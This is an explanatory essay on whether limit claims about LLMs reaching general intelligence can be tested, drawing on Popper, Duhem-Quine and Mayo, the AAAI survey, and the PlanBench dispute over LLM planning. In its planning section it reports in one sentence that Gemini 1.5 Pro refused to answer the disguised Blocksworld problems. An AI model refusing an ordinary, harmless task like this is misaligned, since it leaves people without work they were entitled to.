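# Can claims that an AI architecture will never reach general intelligence be tested?

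## What claims about the limits of an AI architecture say

A limit claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that systems with a given architecture cannot reach a given capability. An architecture is the design of a learning system, which stays the same while its builders increase the system's size, data and computing power. The capability in dispute today is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. The architecture is usually the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The opposite of a limit claim is a sufficiency claim, which is that the architecture will reach the capability if its builders scale it far enough.

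The best-known claim about the limits of LLMs comes from Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models", systems meant to predict how the physical world behaves. In a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, which summed up his view as being that LLMs are a dead end on the road to AGI. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* quoted him on machine abilities beyond the human level, from a conference in Gurugram that same month, as saying "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs". On 30 November, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练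 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the text-only claim again, this time from an interview.

These wordings differ in meaning. Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so the newspaper's summary applies to them but the sentence LeCun spoke at the summit does not. If an LLM one day matched people without surpassing them, that would refute the "dead end" claim but not the remark about superintelligence.

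The heads of the large laboratories seem to hold the opposite view. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was three to five years away. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, quotes both. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that shortly before LeCun spoke in India, Altman had suggested early versions of superintelligence could emerge within a few years. In December, *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố*, on the Vietnamese business site CafeF, contrasted LeCun with Meta's current AI chief, who expected superintelligence to overtake people in a little more than a year.

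Predicting a date for AGI is not a sufficiency claim unless the prediction names an architecture, and Altman named none in that sentence. One of the industry estimates collected in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gave five to ten years, on condition of "a few big breakthroughs" beyond today's LLMs. LeCun could accept that estimate without changing his position. An actual sufficiency claim dates from 2022, when Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that "scaling data, compute and parameters" could produce an agent capable at a large number of tasks and quick to adapt to more. Their sentence does not call such an agent general intelligence, but *Position* (2026), which argues for building AGI out of several cooperating components, quotes it as the view it opposes.

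### What training and scaling change

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. The basic unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Engineers arrange such units in layers, each feeding the next. Without the non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

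The transformer is a way of arranging these layers. Google scientists introduced it in 2017, and nearly all LLMs use it. The model receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the lists in those proportions. A small network then processes each position separately. After many such layers, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write text, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it and runs the calculation again.

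To set the weights, a training program has the model predict the next token of an existing text and measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. LeCun uses a figure of about 20 trillion tokens for the training of a typical LLM. After this, laboratories train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

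Scaling means increasing the parameters, training data or computation without changing the basic design. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that prediction error falls smoothly as these quantities grow, with each further gain requiring a larger increase than the last. *Position* interprets these shrinking returns as a bottleneck. But the curves measure error in predicting tokens, and nobody can tell from them which abilities a given reduction in error will bring, so they don't settle whether scaling can lead to general intelligence.

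Scaling does not change a model's types of layer, how information passes between them, or the fact that it outputs one token at a time. People who claim that an architecture is limited attribute the obstacle to these fixed features or to the kind of data, while those who think the architecture is sufficient hold that the models are just too small or have seen too little data.

Sceptics blame different features of current AI. LeCun blames text for recording too little of the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that the basic problem is the training of "large feedforward circuits", networks in which signals run one way from input to output. He argued that such circuits must become enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. Russell's objection would still apply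 to a network of that type trained on video, though LeCun's statement at the summit would not. Roitblat's objection is broader still. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that "current and foreseeable" generative models cannot reach AGI because they depend heavily on people to supply well-structured problems, an architecture and training data.

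### A disputed target

General intelligence is harder to define than a transformer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other researchers require this on every task, or require learning as efficient as a person's. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word gives the impression of a shared goal.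 LeCun rejects the term because, he argues, human beings are themselves highly specialised and only think they are general. He prefers "human-level intelligence", but that term doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

### What it takes for a claim to be testable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. A falsifiable claim can still be true. The law of conservation of energy, for example, rules out a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. Inventors have presented such machines for centuries, and anyone can test one by measuring the energy that goes in and comes out. A machine that passed would refute the law. But if defenders of the law said that every successful machine's output was not *real*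 energy, no measurement could refute it, and the law would no longer predict anything. Limit claims about AI can become untestable in the same way if defenders say that each success is not real "intelligence". Sufficiency claims face a similar risk with "scale", since a defender can respond to any failure by asking for a larger model.

### How common the doubt is

Many others share LeCun's view. AI Impacts catalogued arguments of this type, without ranking them, in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. By January 2026, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* called his opinion "more or less consensus", though this was a journalist's impression, with no count to support it.

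The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel's report on the future of the field, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder also reported this figure in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About a fifth of those surveyed were students. Two thirds (67%) gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory; 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

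The result is evidence of doubt, but it supports a narrower claim than the headlines reported. Respondents judged current AI approaches in general, whereas Live Science reported that they had judged large language models. "Unlikely" is also much weaker than "cannot". Someone who gives scaling a one-in-five chance of reaching AGI belongs among the 76% without claiming that scaling can never get there. Gizmodo, in *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, nevertheless presented the finding as a verdict that the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way.

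The number of people behind the percentage is uncertain too. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment), for which AAAI warned of self-selection. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% is a proportion of about 150 to 260 people, not 475. The survey is also old for this field. Some respondents cited the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

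Other answers in the survey suggest what the doubters had in mind. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic of the kind programmers write down. Few LLM builders work that way. Yet the panel's chapter on embodied AI reports no intrinsic obstacle to machines of human-level ability. The disagreement is about how to build such machines, much as it is for LeCun, who has no doubt that superintelligence will come.

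Experts interviewed about AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 leaned the other way. *Big Picture AI Safety* found that many of them expected the first human-level AI to belong to the same paradigm as GPT-4, "probably scaled up", with some new tweaks and added software to let it act on its own. People who work on the risks of advanced AI may well be more inclined than most to expect it, and academics may be more inclined to doubt a programme that only companies can afford. But the two groups may disagree less than it seems. A respondent who expects scaling plus "tweaks" to succeed can consistently tell a pollster that scaling alone will fail. How much the groups disagree depends on how large a tweak can be before it counts as a new approach.

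### What hangs on the answer

Investment is one thing that depends on whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that investors had put hundreds of billions into an industry that counts on LLMs getting there, and he called the idea "complete BS". His own company had recently raised over $1 billion for the alternative, so both sides have a financial interest. LeCun probably overstates how much the industry depends on LLMs reaching that level. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told Live Science that the industry is betting on valuable applications, which can be profitable without AGI. Semafor went further and argued that it doesn't matter whether LLMs are the path, since every large technology company has to offer good ones anyway. That is plausible for a company's product plans,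 but much less so for a public funder deciding whether to support world models, symbolic methods or more computing power.

Forecasts and safety planning also depend on whether scaling will lead to AGI. Sarma and colleagues write that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, and that if they are right, governments would have to speed up their preparations radically or would be too late. If scaling stalls short of AGI, planners probably have longer, though how much longer depends on how soon someone finds what is missing. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several futures without waiting for agreement, and to decide in advance which observations should change the plan, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects on its own. They also found that better definitions will not end the dispute,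 because people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

A test that could change such people's minds has to specify four things before anyone sees the result: the architecture, the target, the conditions and the judge. LeCun's position leaves questions open about all four. One is whether a language model that also learns from video, or that calls on other programs, still counts as an LLM. The target might be human-level intelligence in every area, or something as modest as a robot with a cat's physical competence, which LeCun complained in his keynote that nobody had yet built. The conditions include how much data, computation, time and human help the model may have before a failure counts. The judge applies the pass mark and rules on disputed cases, and would have to be independent of both AMI Labs and the LLM companies,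 since both sides are raising money on the answer.

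## The logical form of a limit claim and what can contradict it

When LeCun said that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by training only on text, he was talking about more than the models that exist. His sentence covers every model that anyone could ever train on text alone, however large. Logicians call a statement about every member of a class *universal*, and all limit claims have this form. Write A(n, d, c) for a system of architecture A with n parameters, dataset d and computing budget c, and G(x) for "system x is generally intelligent". The limit claim is then:

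for every n, every d and every c: not G(A(n, d, c))

The sufficiency claim is *existential*, which means that it asserts at least one case:

for some n, some d and some c: G(A(n, d, c))

If both sides mean the same thing by A and G, each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true. But evidence bears on the two claims differently.

### One success and any number of failures

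Suppose engineers train one system, with particular values of n, d and c, and find that it is generally intelligent. The limit claim covers all values, so it implies that this system is not generally intelligent. The finding contradicts this, so the limit claim is false, no matter how many earlier systems failed.

Suppose that a thousand systems fail. These results don't contradict the sufficiency claim, which implies only that some system succeeds. That system could be the next one, or one ten thousand times larger. Since there is no largest n, the engineers can never finish the search.

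Popper made the same point with the statement "there are white ravens". No observation can contradict it, because nobody can search the whole universe, past and future, to show there are none. He therefore put purely existential statements outside empirical science. He also rejected verifiability as the mark of science partly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, it counts "unicorns exist" as scientific.

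Popper thought that an irrefutable statement could still be false and open to discussion. One of his examples was the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper ritual manner. Nobody can try every formula in every manner, but what people know about disease makes the claim implausible, and he thought it reasonable to believe it false. The sufficiency claim is irrefutable in the same sense, and its plausibility depends on what else people know about neural networks.

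One way to make an existential claim testable is to attach it to a theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave them specific properties to look for. A theory of which abilities appear at which scale would make the sufficiency claim testable in the same way.

The other way is to limit the search. Popper contrasted the claim that somewhere there exists a pearl ten times larger than the next largest with the claim that such a pearl is in this box now. Anyone can refute the second claim by opening the box. A deadline has the same effect, since "by the end of 2029, someone will have built a transformer that passes test T" is false if 2029 ends without one. A limit on compute or cost alone leaves too many possibilities to test. "Some model that costs under $10 billion to train would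 pass" still covers every possible dataset, and a single gigabyte of data can take 2^8,000,000,000 different forms. The claim becomes refutable in practice if its proponent also fixes the design, the data and the training method, so that one training run can settle it.

If general intelligence means the ability to do every cognitive task that people can do, then the limit claim amounts to "for every system of this architecture, there is some task that people can do and it cannot". This is a universal statement with an existential one inside it, like another of Popper's irrefutable examples, that every infectious disease has a cure. A model that passed ten thousand tasks would not strictly contradict the claim, because there might still be an untested task that it cannot do.

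*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result formally. It defines generality relative to a task distribution, which is how often each kind of task turns up, and concludes that success on one distribution does not imply generality across all of them. If "general" had to mean success on every possible distribution, no finite test could show that a system had refuted the limit claim. No human could meet that standard either, so it is a poor reading of "human-level". This mostly stops being a problem if both sides agree on a pool of tasks and draw from it at random. If a system passes all of 300 random tasks, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of the pool, and a sceptic who accepted the pool beforehand would have to accept the result.

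### Three strengths of limit claim

Limit claims cover systems that nobody has built as well as existing ones. "No language model today is generally intelligent" is not a limit claim, because it concerns a finite set of existing systems that someone could in principle check one by one. Popper's example of this kind of statement is that no human being now living is taller than eight feet. Limit claims come in three strengths.

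The strongest limit claim is that AGI is impossible in principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a builder would need to model. This claim covers every machine, including language models. A weaker claim is that nobody can build AGI with resources that people could obtain. Russell's complaint that feedforward circuits must become enormous to represent some concepts is closer to this claim, since it leaves open what an enormous circuit might do. The weakest claim is that AGI will not be built by a certain date.

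| Claim about LLMs | What would refute it | What would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | An LLM that reaches the target at any date and any cost, or a valid proof that one could | Any number of failures |
| Impossible with obtainable resources | An LLM that reaches the target on resources people can obtain | A proof that an LLM of unobtainable size would reach it |
| Will not happen by a stated date | An LLM that reaches the target before that date | An LLM that reaches the target the day after |

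Critics can also challenge an argument for impossibility without building anything. *Why machines will still not rule the world* discusses the objection that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. If sound, this objection removes the case against computers in general, but it does not show that a language model is a program that could do what a brain does.

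If an architecture cannot reach general intelligence in principle, it cannot reach it with obtainable resources, and so will not reach it by 2030 or any other date. The reverse implications do not hold, so an optimist's dated forecast can fail without settling the larger question. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was three to five years away. If 2030 ends without it, he will have been wrong about the date, but that would neither prove nor refute the two stronger limit claims. It would not refute the sufficiency claim either, because that claim has no deadline.

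When something arrives earlier than a sceptic forecast, what it refutes depends on what arrived. A generally intelligent LLM would refute all three claims. More often, the forecast was about something smaller, such as an exam score, or a different kind of system reached the milestone first. A sceptic who wrongly predicted that no LLM would pass a certain exam by 2026 can still hold that LLMs will never be generally intelligent. But if the prediction followed from the sceptic's argument for the limit, its failure counts against that argument, even though it doesn't refute the conclusion.

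### Is the scaling hypothesis refutable?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, applied Popper's criterion to the optimists. They divided the hypothesis that ability grows with compute into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is about a model's loss, which is its prediction error on data that its builders held back from training. It states that loss falls as a power law of the compute C:

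loss = a × C^k, where k is negative

They cite measured values of k between −0.07 and −0.35 for tasks in vision, language and audio. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^k, which cuts it by about 15% when k is −0.07 and 55% when k is −0.35. If the loss stopped falling as compute grew, the weak version would be false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this version easy to falsify but uninteresting, because people care about lower loss only for the abilities that are supposed to come with it.

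The strong version of the scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as loss falls. Its proponents don't specify which abilities will emerge or at what scale, so according to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, no result can count against it. If one model shows no new ability, a proponent can still expect one in the next model.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the suddenness may come from the choice of score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, found that an apparent jump in the arithmetic of GPT models vanished when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of marking it right or wrong. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8 and 60% when p is 0.95, so gradual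 improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a machine with a quite different history.

Their verdict on the weak version is too generous. No model can perfectly predict what comes next in a text, so loss cannot fall to zero and every real curve must eventually flatten. Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for this in 2022 by adding a constant floor to their formula. But a researcher who can adjust the floor afterwards can explain away almost any flattening. The weak version can be refuted only if its proponents publish the values of a, k and the floor before the large training run.

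Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the strong version of the emergence hypothesis is hard to test where it promises further abilities, because that promise is an existential claim without a limit. The rest of the hypothesis is easier to test than they allow. If abilities emerge unpredictably, nobody can forecast them from smaller models, so a good record of such forecasts would count against the hypothesis. The result from Schaeffer and colleagues already counts against the claim that abilities emerge suddenly. Optimists could drop the claim of unpredictability and keep what matters to them by announcing the ability, the scale and the score in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend something similar when they ask researchers to preregister experiments by publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand. None of this supports the claim that an architecture has a limit. As they point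 out, things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer, and the lack of a good measure of machine ability does not mean that machines have no ability.

### Can anyone check a reported success?

A limit claim is refutable only if people can recognise the success that would refute it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argued in January that current reports of success fall short of this. His targets are claims that language models reason like people, show general intelligence or discover new science. He holds that such claims fail Popper's test, for several reasons:

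- Companies keep much of the training data private and nobody outside can search it, so a "new" result may already be there, perhaps in other words or another language.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.
- Scientists rarely publish the full record of their exchanges with the model, which would show how much of the discovery was their own.
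- They seldom report failed attempts, and they don't show what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without the model.

Mossel's proposed remedy is to publish the training algorithm, the data, a tool to search the data, the finished model and the complete transcripts.

These are serious problems, but most of them concern the quality of the evidence and don't make the claims irrefutable. "This result is new" is a universal statement meaning that no earlier text contains the result, so a single earlier text that does would refute it. Outsiders have no way to *verify* the statement, but Popper did not require that. Updates are a problem for models that a company runs on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can rerun the same model for years. The missing transcripts leave open who deserves credit for a mathematical proof, but they don't affect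 whether the proof is correct.

Mossel's argument is stronger as a standard for the observation that would refute a limit claim. Popper held that science should admit only statements that different people can test. A company's private report of a generally intelligent model would not meet that condition, so a sceptic could fairly keep the limit claim despite the report. The company would not need to publish everything, however, because an independent examiner could write new tasks in secret, give them to a frozen copy of the model and record every attempt without seeing the training data. The same standard applies to sceptics, who often publish failures of models that have since been replaced, sometimes without the exact prompts.

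### Which assumption to blame

Even a success that everyone can check may not settle the dispute, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem set out in the early twentieth century and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the argument. A hypothesis H yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as beliefs about how the instruments work. If H and the assumptions K₁, K₂ and K₃ together imply an observation, and the observation fails to appear, at least one of the four is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

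Duhem's example was an experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles, combined with assumptions about how water acts on those particles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found the opposite. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory, because a physicist willing to revise the assumptions about water could have kept it.

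A sceptic who predicts from a limit claim that no LLM will pass test T relies on a number of such assumptions:

- Only a generally intelligent system could pass T.
- The systems that take the test belong to the architecture in the claim.
- The model does the work itself, without decisive help from people or from other software.
- The training data do not contain the questions or close variants of them.
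- The examiners mark correctly and count every attempt.

If a model passes, the sceptic can keep the limit claim by giving up any one of these. Optimists can similarly explain a failure by saying that the model was too small, that something went wrong in training, that the testers did too little to draw out what it could do, or that the questions had errors.

Popper's programme can survive this problem, although some writers disagree. An article in Scientific American, for example, concludes that falsification "cannot work even in principle", because an experimental result is not a simple fact that comes directly from nature. Quine did say that a person can hold on to any belief by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, but he did not think all such changes equally reasonable. Scientists can also often test the assumption that someone has blamed for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed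 from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit.

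Sceptics who attribute a high score to leaked questions are offering an explanation that can be tested, as astronomers did when they proposed unseen planets to explain irregular orbits. Neptune turned out to exist and Vulcan didn't. If the sceptics are right, the score should drop sharply on questions written after the model's training ended. If the score holds up and they keep moving on to other assumptions to blame, the limit claim survives each time but predicts less and less. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based his standard for revising theories on the difference between revisions that lead to successful new predictions and those that only protect the theory from contradiction.

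### Surviving a test that could have failed

So far no LLM has refuted the limit claim to the satisfaction of its defenders. How much that supports the claim depends on how likely a refutation would have been if the claim were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this principle. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, says that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if the people who keep it have done little that could have refuted it. Mayo (2025), a statistics article with the same main title, requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that there be a high probability that the hypothesis would *not* have passed so well if it were false. A sincere search for flaws is not enough if the method could never have found them.

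Suppose that LLMs would become generally intelligent if trained with 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that no laboratory has used more than 10²⁷. Every model so far would have failed, just as it would if no LLM of any size could be generally intelligent. These failures are almost no test of that broad claim. They do test the narrower claim that no LLM trained with fewer than 10²⁷ operations is generally intelligent, provided that the laboratories tried varied methods and the testers worked hard to get the best out of each model. Failures can therefore strongly support a limit claim with a stated bound, but a claim about every possible size needs a further argument that covers the sizes no one has tried.

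Mayo uses an example from a paper she criticises to show that evidence can favour a hypothesis over one rival without testing it well. A white swan refutes "all swans are black", so anyone who compares only that hypothesis with "90% of swans are white" will find overwhelming support for the 90%. But one white swan hardly tests that figure, since it is also consistent with 30% or 60%. Similarly, if LLMs failed to reach AGI by 2027, that would favour "never" over "by 2027" but do little to separate "never" from "by 2035".

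Reported successes have to meet the same requirements, and a simple example shows why Mossel's complaint about unreported failures matters. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem by luck and a team makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. A team that publishes only the success has run a test that the model was almost certain to pass by luck.

Mayo's account has opponents. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose 2023 paper she criticises, weigh evidence by likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. They acknowledge that many Bayesians, who use such ratios to update the probability of a hypothesis, deny that severity should matter at all. The dispute makes little difference for failures of small models. A result that is equally probable whether or not the limit claim is true has a likelihood ratio of one,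 and neither school would count it as evidence.

LeCun's claim about text could be severely tested if a laboratory trained a model on text alone, at the largest scale it could afford, and gave it tasks that optimists had publicly predicted it would pass. Most leading models now train on images as well, so few laboratories have a commercial reason to run that experiment, and the claim may go unrefuted for years because nobody tests it.

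## Deciding which systems count as the same architecture

After a model passes a test, a sceptic can most easily keep a limit claim by deciding that the model never belonged to the architecture in the claim, since this requires a definition but no new experiment. A limit claim covers every system A(n, d, c), so somebody has to determine which changes to a system alter the architecture A and which alter only its size n, its data d or its computing budget c. Training a language model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, for example, could count as more data and more computing or as a new kind of machine.

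### Four ways to draw the boundary

Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the structure of a network, which includes its types of layer and how information passes between them. On this definition, all transformers that output one token at a time share an architecture, whatever they were trained to do, so one trained only on chess games would belong in the same class as ChatGPT. Outsiders can check a model's structure only if its developer has published it.

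Researchers can also define an architecture by its training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards it for answers that people rate highly. More recent training, on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of what the model writes before it. A researcher who uses this definition can count a model with a lot of this last kind of training as a new kind of system, even though its layers are unchanged. In his claim about text, LeCun similarly separates systems by what they learn from.

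An architecture can be defined as the whole system that runs between the question and the answer. This includes the network, any other programs it can call, any procedure for choosing among several answers, and the harness, which is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. Under this definition, a language model with a code interpreter is a different architecture from the same model without one.

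Investors and newspapers tend to go by product lineage. They count ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and any later products from the same companies as LLMs. This boundary is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't describe a design, and it depends on how companies name their products. For example, OpenAI restarted its numbering in 2024 with o1, then returned to the old series with GPT-5.

### Can language models plan?

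The dispute over planning shows how a claim can depend on where a system's boundary is drawn. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argued in 2024 that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning". They believed that LLMs retrieve approximate versions of plans they have seen and don't work out new ones. One of their arguments was that an LLM takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, which a system reasoning in a principled way could not do. But they thought LLMs were useful in a hybrid system they called LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes plans and a separate, reliable program checks them and returns criticisms.

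Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning tests the group built in 2022. Its best-known part consists of 600 problems in Blocksworld, a toy world in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The problems have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same 600 problems but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, so the goal may be to make "object c" crave "object a". Because the logic is identical, the renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a system that relies on remembered texts about stacking blocks should do much worse.

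LLMs did do much worse. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for ten models from four companies. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best score on ordinary Blocksworld, 62.6%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the mystery version, and none of the other nine models reached 5% on it. GPT-4's score rose only to 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words into ordinary ones. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second.

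The same paper covered o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI had released about a week before. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. To check whether the model had seen the strange vocabulary in training, the researchers replaced it with random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had solved none. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, against 65 cents for GPT-4o. In a fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Logistics, a domain about moving packages, with 94% on the ordinary version and 52% on the disguised one.

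As the first paper's title shows, the group dealt with this result by classifying o1 as a "Large Reasoning Model" (LRM) rather than an LLM, so they could still say that LLMs couldn't plan. They noted that OpenAI had presented o1 as a new series and restarted its numbering at 1. They also guessed that o1 differed from earlier models in two ways. It had an additional phase of reinforcement learning, in which it learned which chains of thought (the intermediate text before an answer) lead to correct results, and when answering, it used more computing on some questions than on others, perhaps by exploring several chains. In their view, this new training changed how the model produces an answer, whereas RLHF does not. They concluded that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier LLMs.

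One objection to classifying o1 as something other than an LLM is that the researchers did so after seeing the result, and said they knew very little about how o1 worked. They also listed its capabilities among the things that set it apart. If planning well is a reason not to call a model an LLM, no LLM can ever be found to plan well.

The other objection concerns the guess about the mechanism. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first accepted a similar account. His post *reverse engineering openai o1* described the model as searching while it answers, "unlike traditional autoregressive language models". By December he had changed his mind, and *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argued that o1 could be a single language model that writes one long chain of thought, token by token, like its predecessors. On this account, all the searching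 happened during training, when reinforcement learning tried out many ways of writing and strengthened those that ended in correct answers. This too was an inference from OpenAI's public statements. If it is right, o1 has the same network structure as an ordinary LLM and differs only in its training.

Kambhampati's group has since moved closer to that description. Its paper *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, published at a conference in 2026, describes models of this kind as "transformer-based large language models" that receive further training. The paper also offers a better defence of the original claim than the mystery about o1's design did. During training, an outside program checks the model's answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to make correct answers more likely. The group describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. LLM-Modulo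 used a verifier while the model was in use, whereas the laboratories have used one during training. The group can therefore say that LLMs trained without a verifier still can't plan. That is a reasonable claim about a training method, but it is narrower than "LLMs can't plan".

The broader version can now be tested without knowing what is inside o1. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, many of them far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks compared with PlanBench's maximum of five. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. They also made a disguised version of the problems by replacing names with random strings.

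| System | Ordinary problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1 matters most for deciding which systems count as the same architecture, although it isn't the best model in the table. Its maker has published its weights and described its training, so outsiders know that it is a transformer that writes one token after another. It solved 93 disguised problems, while GPT-4.1 solved none. This refutes the claim that transformers cannot plan at all. The weaker claim that they cannot plan reliably might still be true, since R1 failed on most of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results make even that claim hard to defend, unless "reliably" means with a guarantee of correctness, which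 conventional planners offer and language models don't.

Memory may have helped Gemini get its result. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's intermediate text and found that it often recognised a disguised domain, such as Sokoban, from the structure of the rules. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those four the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by only seven in total. Gemini also solved far fewer problems than the conventional planner in some domains (16 against 31 in Rovers), and it needed vastly more computing.

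Corrêa and colleagues treat GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as generations of one family and conclude that the newest LLMs overturn the earlier finding. Kambhampati's group could accept every number in the table and still disagree, because GPT-5 was trained specifically for reasoning problems. The two groups would then disagree about whether GPT-5 counts as the same architecture as the earlier models, not about what it can do.

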